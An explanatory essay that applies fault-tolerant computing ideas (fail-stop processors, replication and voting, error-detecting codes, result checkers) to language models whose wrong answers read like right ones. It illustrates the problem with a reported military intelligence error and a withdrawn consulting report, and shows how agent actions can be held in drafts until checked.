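# Making AI errors conspicuous rather than silent: what fault-tolerant computing offers language models

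## What makes an error silent

A silent error is a wrong result that arrives with nothing to distinguish it from a right one. An announced error comes with a halt, an error message, a flag or a refusal to answer before anyone relies on it. Fault-tolerant computing is the branch of computer engineering that tries to keep a system's service correct while some of its parts go wrong. Engineers have worked on it since the 1950s, and much of their effort goes into making faults evident before anyone relies on a faulty part's output. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, pose the same problem because they write fluently even when they are wrong, so a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one.

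A crash is a familiar example of a conspicuous error. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) gives a timeline for a typical crash on a large transaction-processing system with many users. Three minutes after the problem occurs, the operator decides to restart the machine. By minute 8 the operator has saved a copy of the machine's state, and by minute 17 the operating system and the database are running again. Reconnecting the terminals takes most of the next hour, and the users are back at work after 90 minutes. A well-managed system of the time crashed like this about once every two weeks, which Gray thought unacceptable for hospitals and steel mills. Still, the operator knew within minutes that something was wrong, and engineers could analyze the saved state afterward.

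Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that placed components of a nuclear weapons program on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying.

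Everyone could see the harm from the crash at once, while the harm from the wrong answer started at nothing and grew with each step people took because of it. The second use of AI made matters worse, because the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The error would then be discovered only if somebody decided to look, which can take a long time. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents that contained AI-generated fabrications and mangled citations. Sherman (2026) described the report's withdrawal only in June 2026, in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, after the AI-detection company GPTZero had analyzed it.

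### Faults, errors and failures

Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues wrote *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) to record the minimum that specialists in reliable computing agree on. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

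Failures also spread, because one component's failure becomes a fault for any component that receives the wrong result. In the ship case, the original fault led the chatbot to misidentify the cargo, but no public account explains what it was. The chatbot failed when it gave the analyst its answer. That answer was an external fault for the analyst's report, and the report was an external fault for the people planning the interception.

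Most writing on AI uses "error" for the wrong result itself, which Avizienis and colleagues would class as a failure, and "silent error" follows that looser usage. The word "silent" conflicts even more with their 2004 taxonomy, where a silent failure means that no output arrives at all. A fail-silent system stops producing output when it fails, which engineers usually consider good behavior. A silent error in AI is close to the opposite, because the output arrives on time and looks fine but is wrong. The taxonomy's term for this is "unsignaled failure".

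Avizienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, since a written specification can be mistaken, and they concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". This hardly matters for a processor adding two numbers. But a question put to a language model often has no specification beyond its own wording, so people can disagree about whether an answer is wrong, and therefore about how many silent errors a model makes.

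### How a component can fail

The simplest failure is a crash, in which a component stops and does nothing more. Other components may be unable to tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a missing message can be detected only by its failure to arrive within some fixed time. Using such a time limit requires assuming that messages have a maximum delay and that clocks agree to within a known margin.

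*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) defines a fail-stop component as one that responds to a failure by moving to a state in which other components can detect the failure, and then stopping. Gray calls the software equivalent "fail-fast", meaning that the program either works correctly or detects the fault, signals it and stops. Programmers approximate this by having the program routinely check its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures.

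A component can also keep running and return a wrong value. Most silent errors happen this way, because a component that receives a plausible value cannot detect from the value alone that it is wrong.

A Byzantine failure is arbitrary behavior by a faulty part, which can include sending different values to different recipients and even colluding with other faulty parts. The name comes from a thought experiment by Lamport and his co-authors, in which generals, some of them traitors, must agree by messenger on whether to attack or retreat. Hardware can fail this way without malice. A faulty input unit can put a marginal signal on a wire that some processors will read as 0 and others as 1.

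These differences affect how much equipment a service needs. Schneider shows that a service can survive *t* faulty copies of a program with *t* + 1 copies in total if every failure is fail-stop, because any copy still producing output is producing correct output. If failures are Byzantine, the service needs at least 2*t* + 1 copies so that the correct ones can outvote the rest. Surviving two failures therefore takes three copies if the failures are fail-stop and five if they are Byzantine.

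Gray compares John von Neumann's early analysis of redundancy, which called for a factor of 20,000 to reach a hundred years between failures, with the commercial machines of the 1980s, which managed with a factor of two. Von Neumann assumed less reliable components, but Gray attributes the difference mainly to modular design, with modules that either function properly or stop. The field evidence is encouraging but limited. Gray studied seven months of reports on more than 2,000 systems made by Tandem Computers, his employer at the time, and calculated that they had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults. Fewer than one in a thousand of these faults interrupted service or led to a double failure. However, the reports covered only outages, so they would not have included a machine that kept running and returned a wrong bank balance.

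Halting also has drawbacks, since a patient monitor that stops is no use to the patient. Avizienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the goals that can conflict.

### What a language model produces when it is wrong

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, often by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers.

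Nothing in this loop corresponds to an invalid result. When an ordinary program divides a whole number by zero, the processor or the programming language typically signals an error. When a language model is asked about something it never learned, it still computes a table of probabilities, and since these always sum to one, there is always a next token. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, which the model produces when training has made it likely, and those may not be the cases where it would otherwise have answered wrongly. The probabilities do carry some information about doubt, but they measure how likely the next token is, not whether a statement is true. If a true statement has ten natural wordings, each may get a low probability.

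A model that has learned something false in training has a kind of fault that is unusual for a computer engineer. Its answer can be wrong even when the chip does every multiplication correctly, the software runs exactly as written, and all the checks built into the hardware pass.

People usually give clues about where they are likely to be wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, and that someone who gets calculus wrong is also likely to answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. Language models' errors seemed to them to be scattered across subjects, and the models sounded as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Schneier and Sanders were writing an essay and did not measure these patterns, and models now differ widely in how often they guess.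 But when a model does guess, its tone is a poor guide to whether it is right.

Many models can now use tools. In a tool call, the model writes text in an agreed format, such as a command to open a file, and the surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text. An agent is a model that does this over many steps. Tools bring back some announced errors, since trying to open a missing file produces an error message. But that message is only more text for the model to continue from, and the person in charge may read only the model's final summary.

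### Four outcomes and their arithmetic

An answer can be right or wrong, and flagged or unflagged, which gives four outcomes. A flag is anything that warns the user, including a refusal to answer. For a refusal, "right" and "wrong" refer to the answer the model would otherwise have given. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its warning system flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The second column of figures is for a better model with the same warning system and only 10 wrong answers.

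| Outcome, per 1,000 answers | 100 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged (announced error) | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong and not flagged (silent error) | 40 | 4 |
| Right but flagged (false alarm) | 45 | 49.5 |
| Right and not flagged | 855 | 940.5 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Share of flags that are true | 57% | 11% |

In the first case, a user who trusts only unflagged answers faces an error rate of 4.5% (40 in 895), compared with 10% without flags. But the user then has 105 flagged answers to check, 60 of which are wrong.

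The better model leaves far fewer silent errors, but about eight flags in nine are now false. A user who learns this from experience will probably stop reading the flags, and the six flagged errors will then do as much harm as silent ones. The warning system has not changed, but nearly all the answers it checks are now right, so flagging even 5% of those produces far more false flags than true ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong answers flagged and *f* the share of right answers flagged, then the share of flags that are true is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). To keep that share at 57% while *p* falls from 10% to 1%, *f* must fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

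Silent errors accumulate over long tasks. If each of an agent's steps has the odds in the first column and errors occur independently, the chance that twenty unflagged steps are all correct is (855/895)^20, or about 40%. This figure is only a rough guide because real steps are not independent. An early mistake tends to spoil later work, and a later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake.

The word "coverage" has two meanings here. Avizienis and colleagues use it for the probability that a fault-tolerance technique works, given that a fault or error has occurred. For the warning system in the table, this probability is 60%, and "detection rate" is a plainer name for it. Machine-learning papers on models that may decline to answer use "coverage" for the share of questions the model does answer, or its answer rate. If the model withholds every flagged answer, its answer rate in the first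 case is 89.5%. Raising one rate can lower the other. For example, a model that declines every question has a detection rate of 100% and an answer rate of zero.

### Three techniques and their counterparts

Fault-tolerant machines halt, compare redundant copies and use error-detecting codes. The natural counterparts for language models are abstention (declining to answer), self-checking (testing their own results) and verification of their output by something else, though none is an exact match. Avizienis and colleagues observe that a technique can fall short because someone built it badly, or because the faults that occur differ from the ones its designers assumed. The second problem is the greater worry when engineers apply a technique designed for circuits to language models.

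Halting and abstention both replace a wrong result with a visible absence of one. But Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), states that real processors are not fail-stop. He approximates the behavior by running a program on several processors and having others compare what they write, so the decision to halt does not depend on the failing processor. When a language model abstains, the decision usually comes from the same learned network that would have produced the wrong answer, and whatever caused an error about the ship's cargo may also cause an error about whether to abstain. Abstention is also narrower than halting, since the model declines one question and continues with the next.

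Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers, as Schneier and Sanders recommend doing with slightly different wordings, is a form of redundancy that resembles self-checking. According to *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, majority voting assumes that all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Two correct answers from a language model may be worded very differently, so a person or program has to judge whether they agree. Wrong answers that agree are a more serious problem. Avizienis and colleagues accept identical copies as protection against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, but they require separately designed versions to protect against design faults that recur whenever the same input does. A false belief learned in training looks much more like a design fault, and every run of the model carries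 it. Repeated runs can therefore produce a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent components fail on the same input and often in the same way. Asking a model to reread its own answer is an even looser form of redundancy, because the second pass starts from the first pass's conclusion.

An error-detecting code adds extra bits computed from the data, so that common kinds of damage leave a pattern no valid data could have. The simplest code adds one bit to make the number of ones even. Any single flipped bit then makes the count odd and exposes the damage, but two flipped bits go undetected. Running a model's program against a test suite, or its proof through a proof checker, is similar in that a mechanical rule rejects bad output without relying on the model's judgment. However, a code only checks whether data have survived storage or transmission, so a false statement stored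 perfectly always passes. Output verification checks whether the content is right, which is harder and requires something to check against. A mathematical proof can be checked against the rules of logic, and a program against its tests, though these cover only some cases. The claim about the ship's cargo could be checked only against the underlying intelligence, which officials had to go back and read.

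## Mathematical results on machines that halt when they fail

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a method for designing fault-tolerant systems based on fail-stop processors, which halt before the effects of an internal failure become visible. Real processors do not behave this way, so the mathematical problem was how closely engineers could approximate them with ordinary parts. The solution has a proof, but the proof's assumptions mostly do not hold for language models.

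### Three properties

In 1984, Schneider split the idea into three properties:

- **Halt on failure:** a processor stops instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- **Failure status:** any processor can detect that another has failed and therefore halted.
- **Stable storage:** part of each processor's storage survives every failure and stays readable to the others. The rest is private and disappears when the processor fails.

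Halting keeps bad values from spreading, but it leaves the task unfinished. If the task has a deadline, other processors must be able to detect that its processor has stopped and read a trustworthy record of its progress. With all three properties, a system that needs *N* processors can survive *f* failures if it has *N* + *f*, because the remaining processors divide up the work of any that halt.

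Failure status is hard to achieve. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) states that nobody can implement the fail-stop model in an asynchronous system, which has no limit on how long a message or a computation may take. Schneider's design therefore requires synchronized clocks and a maximum message delay.

### Building one from ordinary processors

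Schneider's *k*-fail-stop processor is a group of ordinary processors that together behave like a single fail-stop one, as long as no more than *k* of them fail. In the group, *k* + 1 processors each run the program, and 2*k* + 1 processors each hold a copy of the stable storage. A program processor may compute nonsense in its private memory without harming anyone. Its failure can affect the outside only through a write to stable storage, so Schneider puts all the checking there. A write goes through four steps:

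1. Each program processor sends its write request, with a timestamp, to all the storage processors. It uses a Byzantine agreement protocol, which ensures that the healthy storage processors all settle on the same version of the request, even if a faulty sender gives them different ones.
2. Each storage processor waits long enough for every request with that timestamp to arrive.
3. It checks that it has exactly one request from each of the *k* + 1 program processors and that all the requests are identical. If so, it makes the change.
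4. Otherwise it leaves the storage alone, sets a variable called *failed* to true and sends every program processor an order to halt. A program processor obeys once *k* + 1 storage processors have sent the order, so *k* faulty ones cannot stop it by themselves.

An outside processor reads the storage by querying all 2*k* + 1 storage processors and accepting the value that at least *k* + 1 of them return. It reads *failed* the same way to check whether the group has halted.

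With *k* = 1, there are two program processors and three storage processors. Suppose the program should record a bank balance of 100, but a fault makes one program processor compute 90. The storage processors receive one request for 100 and one for 90, so they keep the old balance, set *failed* to true and halt both program processors. The healthy processor is halted too because the requests don't show which balance is correct. In Schneider's design, both processors then run diagnostics, and any that passes returns to service. If the faulty processor sends nothing, the storage processors receive only one of the two requests they need, and they again halt both program processors. If the fault is in a storage processor instead, the other two still report the correct balance, and a reader accepts their value.

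Suppose both program processors compute 90. Their requests match, all three storage processors record 90, and *failed* stays false. Anyone who reads the balance gets the wrong figure, even though the storage processors are working correctly. This is a silent error, but the proof still holds because it allows for only *k* = 1 failure and here there are two. If the two processors had failed differently, one with 90 and the other with 80, the mismatch would still have halted them.

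The danger is therefore that both processors will make the same error. If each is wrong on one write in a thousand and they fail independently, both will be wrong on one write in a million, and they will give the same wrong value even less often. But if a single cause makes both wrong in the same way, a wrong value gets through on one write in a thousand, as often as it would with one processor.

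A larger *k* makes an undetected failure less likely but cannot rule one out. Enough failures would disable all the error detection in any finite collection of hardware, so Schneider treats the fail-stop processor as an ideal that the construction approaches as *k* grows. Protection also requires a lot of equipment. By Schneider's formulas, an application that needs ten processors and must survive one failure takes 44 real processors in the simplest version, four for each of eleven fail-stop processors. If three machines can hold the storage for all eleven, the total drops to 25.

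### Why two copies can be enough

Gray mainly credited modular design for the drop in the redundancy factor from von Neumann's 20,000 to two. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle of wires made the whole system fail. In a modular machine, the failed part stops, a spare takes over within seconds, and users notice at most a short delay.

Gray's example is a pair of discs that hold the same data. Each disc could be expected to have a hard fault about once a year. If a technician repairs a failed disc within 24 hours, the pair fails only if the second disc breaks down during that time, which Gray estimated would happen less than once in 1,000 years. Tandem's field reports showed more than 5 million hours between double failures, or about 570 years, which is shorter than Gray's estimate but far longer than a disc stays in use.

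Two discs are enough only because the system can tell which one has failed. If one disc returned a wrong bank balance, comparing the two would reveal the disagreement but not the right balance. Schneider therefore needs only *k* + 1 copies of the program, which can expose a failure, but 2*k* + 1 copies of the storage, which must keep giving correct values despite failures. Tandem built fail-fast behavior into its hardware, and Schneider observes that such designs rely on engineering data about how components usually fail. His own construction assumes nothing about how they fail, but he concedes that it may be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications. Gray's factor of two does not apply to a language model, because its usual failure is a plausible wrong answer.

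### Voting and comparison

With three copies, a designer can take a majority vote instead of halting. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a computer designed for a planned type of aircraft that would depend on it for stability. Several processors run each task, and a processor that needs the result typically takes the value that two out of three report. The vote hides a single failure from the flight controls, but the processors record every disagreement, and a supervising program uses the records to identify the faulty unit and move its tasks elsewhere. Without the records, the faulty unit would stay in service until a second failure left the remaining healthy copy in the minority.

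*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies majority voting to language-model agents. It classes their errors as crash faults because they are incorrect but not adversarial. But a mistaken agent, unlike a crashed one, still produces an answer. If a majority of the agents give the same wrong answer, the vote returns it with no sign of error.

The table compares voting with halting on disagreement, assuming that each copy is wrong 10% of the time, that copies fail independently and, as a worst case, that wrong copies always give the same wrong answer.

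| Arrangement | Right result released | Wrong result released | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Two copies, halt if they differ | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Three copies, majority vote | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Three copies, halt unless all agree | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |

Voting releases the most right answers, but it also lets through more wrong ones than either arrangement that halts. A simple compromise is to release the majority's answer and flag it whenever the vote was split. In this example, the flag would mark 2.7 of the 2.8 percentage points of error, but it would also mark right answers 24.3% of the time. If the copies share all their faults, they are all right or all wrong together, and every arrangement in the table does exactly as well as one copy.

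### The assumptions, tested on a language model

Replication assumes that copies fail independently, that healthy copies produce identical outputs, that a correct result is defined, and that every effect crosses a boundary where something can check it.

Schneider relies on physical separation to make failures independent, but separation doesn't protect against mistakes in the program. Gray points out that two processors running the same instructions in lockstep will execute any programming bug together and fail in the same way. Runs of one language model likewise share all its false beliefs, whichever machines they run on.

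Gray found that retrying works surprisingly well for ordinary software. In error logs from several dozen systems, only one software fault in 132 recurred when a backup process repeated the operation, because the rest depended on passing conditions such as timing. Asking a language model again can similarly correct an error caused by random sampling, but an error caused by a false belief is more likely to recur. Using different models avoids shared weights, but the models may have learned from much of the same text, so experiments are needed to measure how independently they fail.

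The assumption of identical outputs fails more obviously. Schneider's 1990 tutorial requires that the sequence of requests completely determine a program's outputs. Random sampling breaks this rule, and turning sampling off does not fully fix the problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The software serving a model changes the order depending on how many requests it processes together, which varies with how busy the server is. A tiny difference can then change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. In the company's test, which *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* recounts, 1,000 identical requests to a large model produced 80 different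 outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens.

Engineers can fix this by keeping the order of additions constant. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' own version. But perfect reproducibility doesn't help catch false beliefs. Two identical runs of one model give the same answers, including the false ones, so a mismatch between them can reveal only a fault in the machinery. Some operators of training clusters replay computations bit for bit to find such faults. The copies have to differ from each other to expose a false belief, and then healthy copies will also differ in their wording.

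One way around this is to compare meanings instead of words. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, had agents judge claims and explain their verdicts, then used a second model to turn each explanation into a vector, so that the angle between two vectors indicated how different the explanations were. The honest agents' explanations were widely scattered, and a tenth of them lay about one radian or more from the center of the group. The protocol accepted only explanations within 0.65 radians of the center, so it would have rejected these. It would also have accepted 90% of the subtler explanations that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Requiring a stricter output format reduced the scatter of honest explanations twenty-fold and made the corrupted ones stand out.

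The drawback of a narrow format is that if agents report only a verdict, two groups can reach the same one for incompatible reasons and leave identical records. Schneider addressed a milder version of this problem in sensors, where copies of a program that read a changing value at slightly different moments send different numbers. He took the median of the numbers, which can't be done with paragraphs.

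The storage processors in Schneider's construction check only whether the requests agree, not whether a value meets a specification. This works because non-faulty copies of a deterministic program can produce only one result. A question for a language model, however, may have several acceptable answers or no defined answer. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) offers a partial substitute. Its list of faults in replicated agents includes the hallucinated premise, a statement that nothing in a shared log of evidence supports. A program or a second model can try to check for that support, although a mistaken log entry may support a false statement. The list also includes validator errors, in which the validator approves an unsafe action or rejects a safe one.

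Engineers can do more about the boundary than about the other assumptions. In Schneider's construction, a wrong value can get out only through stable storage, whereas an agent usually has many ways out, including files, running programs and outside services. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works on a database through a Python program. If engineers isolate only the program, the agent's trial edits leak into the shared database. If they isolate only the database, the program keeps outdated information about it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that none of six widely used agent frameworks reliably held back every effect during a stop, and that the remedy works only if every effect has to pass through an outside gate.

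### Holding an agent's edits in a draft

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to refund customers it charged twice in March. The shop's software makes two isolated copies of the database and runs the agent separately in each. When both runs finish, an ordinary program compares the rows they changed. If the changes match, the program applies them to the real database. If they differ, it discards both copies, records the mismatch and alerts an employee.

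This is close to Schneider's construction with *k* = 1, and most of the parts already exist. Database engineers have long used transactions, which Gray describes as groups of operations that either all take effect or leave no trace. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches, or drafts, as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes operating-system support for giving each run its own isolated copy of the files. The system applies the first copy that succeeds, for example by passing a set of tests, and invalidates the rest. That suits an agent trying several approaches to one problem, but the system doesn't compare the copies, so it can't detect when the runs disagree.

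Comparing database rows avoids much of the trouble with wording, since "refund order 1187" looks the same in both drafts even if the two runs explained it differently. Someone still has to decide which fields to ignore, such as timestamps and free-text notes. Suppose order 1187 came from a customer who deliberately bought the same lamp twice in one day. If only one run mistakes this for a double charge, the drafts differ and the refund stops. But if both runs do, the drafts match and the shop wrongly refunds a lamp. An error like this takes two coinciding failures in Schneider's processors, but here a single bad assumption in the model is enough.

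The arrangement provides stable storage. The real database stays untouched while the runs work, and abandoning a draft leaves no trace in it. But the storage is stable only if the final step applies all the changes or none, which becomes difficult when the data are in several places. *Chronos* (2026) tested agents whose reports needed matching records in two separate data stores. When 32 agents merged their work without coordination, only 10 finished cleanly, and a monitoring program found 154 cases of half-applied changes. Letting one agent work at a time prevented these but took 6,876 seconds, compared with 378 seconds for the paper's coordinated method.

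The arrangement also provides failure status, because any other program can read the record of the mismatch. The shop still needs a time limit for runs that stop responding, and will sometimes abandon a run that was only waiting for a slow tool.

The shop only partly achieves halt on failure. Comparing the runs stops errors on which they disagree, but not errors they share, and it does not control effects outside the database. If a run emails a customer about a refund while its edits are still in draft, discarding the draft will not bring the email back. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by holding outgoing actions in an outbox and releasing them only after a check of the whole task. In tests on 45 workflows designed to end in a policy violation, Cordon stopped all 45 before any harmful effect went out, while defenses modeled on existing products stopped 14.

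That is strong evidence for holding actions back, but it concerns violations that a written policy could identify. Cordon's check depends on the user's intent, the authority the user has given the agent and the system's policy, and no policy forbids a refund that is merely mistaken. The definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026) has the same limit. Under it, an agent's work takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain invariants, so someone has to state those conditions precisely enough to exclude the second lamp.

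### When there is no safe way to stop

If the comparison stops the refunds, the database stays as it was and some customers wait. Stopping does little harm there because doing nothing is safe, at least for a while, which isn't true for a rocket in flight.

On its first flight, in June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measured its orientation and motion. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that converting a number from one format to another raised an error about 37 seconds into the flight, and both units shut down almost simultaneously. The rocket then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The units performed well at announcing errors. Their specification required them to report the failure, save a record of it and stop,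 and investigators later recovered the record from the wreckage.

The board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". A unit could not restart in flight because it would have had to work out the rocket's orientation from scratch. The designers had expected random hardware failures, for which a healthy backup makes sense, but the fault was in the software that both units ran. The error arose in a function left over from Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need after lift-off. The board suggested that the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

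This is also why Wensley and colleagues chose voting for an aircraft that could not fly safely without its computer. In his 1984 paper, Schneider notes that moving a task from a halted processor to another takes time, whereas a vote hides the failure without that delay, so halting may not suit applications with tight deadlines. Stopping a faulty part can also be difficult. In his 1990 tutorial, Schneider describes a system that disables a faulty wing-flap actuator by opening a cutoff valve, and he warns that the valve might not work either.

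An agent can get into a similar position partway through a task, for example when it has shut down an old server but not yet started the new one. Halting at that point leaves the service down. The designer can have the agent start and check the replacement first, so that the old server is still running if the comparison fails.

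## Mathematical results on codes, result checkers and proof checking

Comparing two copies of a program cannot expose an error that both copies share, such as the mistaken refund for the second lamp. Some checks avoid this problem by testing whether a result has a property that every correct result must have. These checks work best when few wrong results have that property.

### Codes that expose damaged data

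The simplest code, a single parity bit, detects one flipped bit but not two. Around 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how to predict the number of flipped bits that any code can detect. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, the distance between 10110 and 10011 is two. A code is a list of valid strings, or codewords, and its distance *d* is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of them.

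The distance *d* of a code is the smallest number of symbol changes that can turn one codeword into another. If a fault changes between 1 and *d* − 1 symbols, the result can't be a codeword, and a reader who knows the code will notice the error. A parity code has a distance of 2, so it exposes a single flipped bit. A code that writes a bit three times has the codewords 000 and 111, so its distance is 3 and it exposes one or two flipped bits.

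The reader could also repair damage by choosing the nearest codeword, so that 001 becomes 000. But if two bits of 000 flip, the reader receives 011 and changes it to 111, which turns a visible error into a silent one. Majority voting among three copies has the same drawback.

Practical codes make valid strings very rare. With 32 check bits, only about one string in 4.3 billion is valid, so random damage almost never produces a valid string. This assumes the damage is unrelated to the code. If a program alters the data and then computes new check bits, the altered data will always pass the check. The same is true if a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly and the wrong product is then stored with check bits that match it.

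### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, designed a code that stays valid through matrix arithmetic. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in running a language model. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second.

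Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Now add up the columns of *A* to get (4, 6), and multiply that by *B*:

- 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
- 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The columns of the product must have the same sums, because adding the rows of *A* before multiplying by *B* gives the same result as adding the rows of the product afterward. The sums match, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. Similarly, multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B* gives the row sums of the product, 41 and 93.

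Suppose a fault changes the 43 to 48.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 48 | 50 | 98 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 67 | 72 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 1 are both 5 too high. The wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 5 repairs it.

Huang and Abraham proved that any two valid grids, with their sums attached, differ in at least four entries, so the check exposes up to three wrong entries, but four can escape it. For example, if the faulty product has the rows (24, 17) and (38, 55), all the sums are still right even though every entry is wrong. A broken processor that computes many entries could produce a pattern like this, so Huang and Abraham spread the work across processors and assume that only one is faulty at a time. The extra hardware becomes a smaller share of the total as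 the matrices grow, whereas running a second copy always doubles the computation.

Rounding can make two sums that should be equal differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance. A tighter tolerance catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. Huang and Abraham thought that an alarm over a large rounding error was often better than an inaccurate result.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a randomized check that can detect any pattern of wrong entries in a matrix product. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the checker draws a random column *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two results always agree.

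If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. The *i*-th number in *Dr* is that entry times the *j*-th number in *r*, plus a contribution from the other columns. Whatever that contribution is, at most one of the two possible values of the *j*-th number, 0 and 1, makes the total zero. The check therefore misses the error at most half the time, and twenty independent draws of *r* all miss it less than once in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the check take about 60 million.

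The faulty product that passed the checksums also passes this check if *r* is (0, 0) or (1, 1), but it fails if *r* is (1, 0) or (0, 1). With *r* = (1, 0), for example, the checker gets (19, 43) from *A* and *B* but (24, 38) from *C*.

The bound holds for any wrong answer, including one that every copy of a buggy program would give. Replication relies on an assumption about how the copies fail, but Freivalds' check requires only that the checker's arithmetic is right and that whoever produced *C* could not predict *r*. Neither method checks the input matrices, so neither can expose false information stored in a language model's weights.

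### Programs that supply evidence for their answers

In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) extended randomized checking to other problems. Their program checker examines a program's answer to a particular input. The checker almost certainly reports a bug if that answer is wrong, and almost certainly accepts the answer if the program is right on every input.

The checker can also ask the program more questions. Suppose the program has to decide whether two networks of points and lines, *G* and *H*, are the same apart from the labels on their points, and it answers that they are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result matches *G*. If *G* and *H* are different, a correct program always gives the right answer. If they are the same, the program cannot tell which one was shuffled, so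 it has only an even chance of giving the expected answer in each round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds.

Asking a language model follow-up questions looks similar, but mathematics rarely ties the answers to questions in prose together this tightly.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to shift work from the checker to the program. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, which is evidence that a simple checker can test. Suppose a host wants to know whether some guests can sit at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, which gives the host nothing to check. If a certifying program answers yes, it also returns a seating plan, and the host can check that each pair of enemies is separated. If it answers no, it returns a ring with an odd number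 of guests, each an enemy of the next. Neighbors in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables alternate around the ring. Because the number of guests is odd, the last one ends up at the same table as the first, who is also an enemy.

The host doesn't have to trust the program or know the theorem that such a ring exists whenever no seating works. If a bug produces a wrong answer, the checker will reject the witness. It will also raise a false alarm by rejecting a right answer that comes with a faulty witness. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, and two of these researchers adopted the approach as a design principle after finding a bug in their software library. The approach suits an unreliable producer such as a language model because the guarantee depends entirely on the checker.

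### Why prose lacks this protection

English has a lot of redundancy, which helps readers catch errors in spelling and grammar but not errors of fact. A reader who sees "the ship carried centrifuje parts" can tell that a word is misspelled. If the sentence says "centrifuge parts" but the ship carried refrigerator parts, nothing in the sentence reveals the mistake.

"The treaty dates from 1846" and "The treaty dates from 1848" differ in one character, and both are valid English. As a code for facts, English therefore has a minimum Hamming distance of 1, which means it does not guarantee that even a one-character error will be detected.

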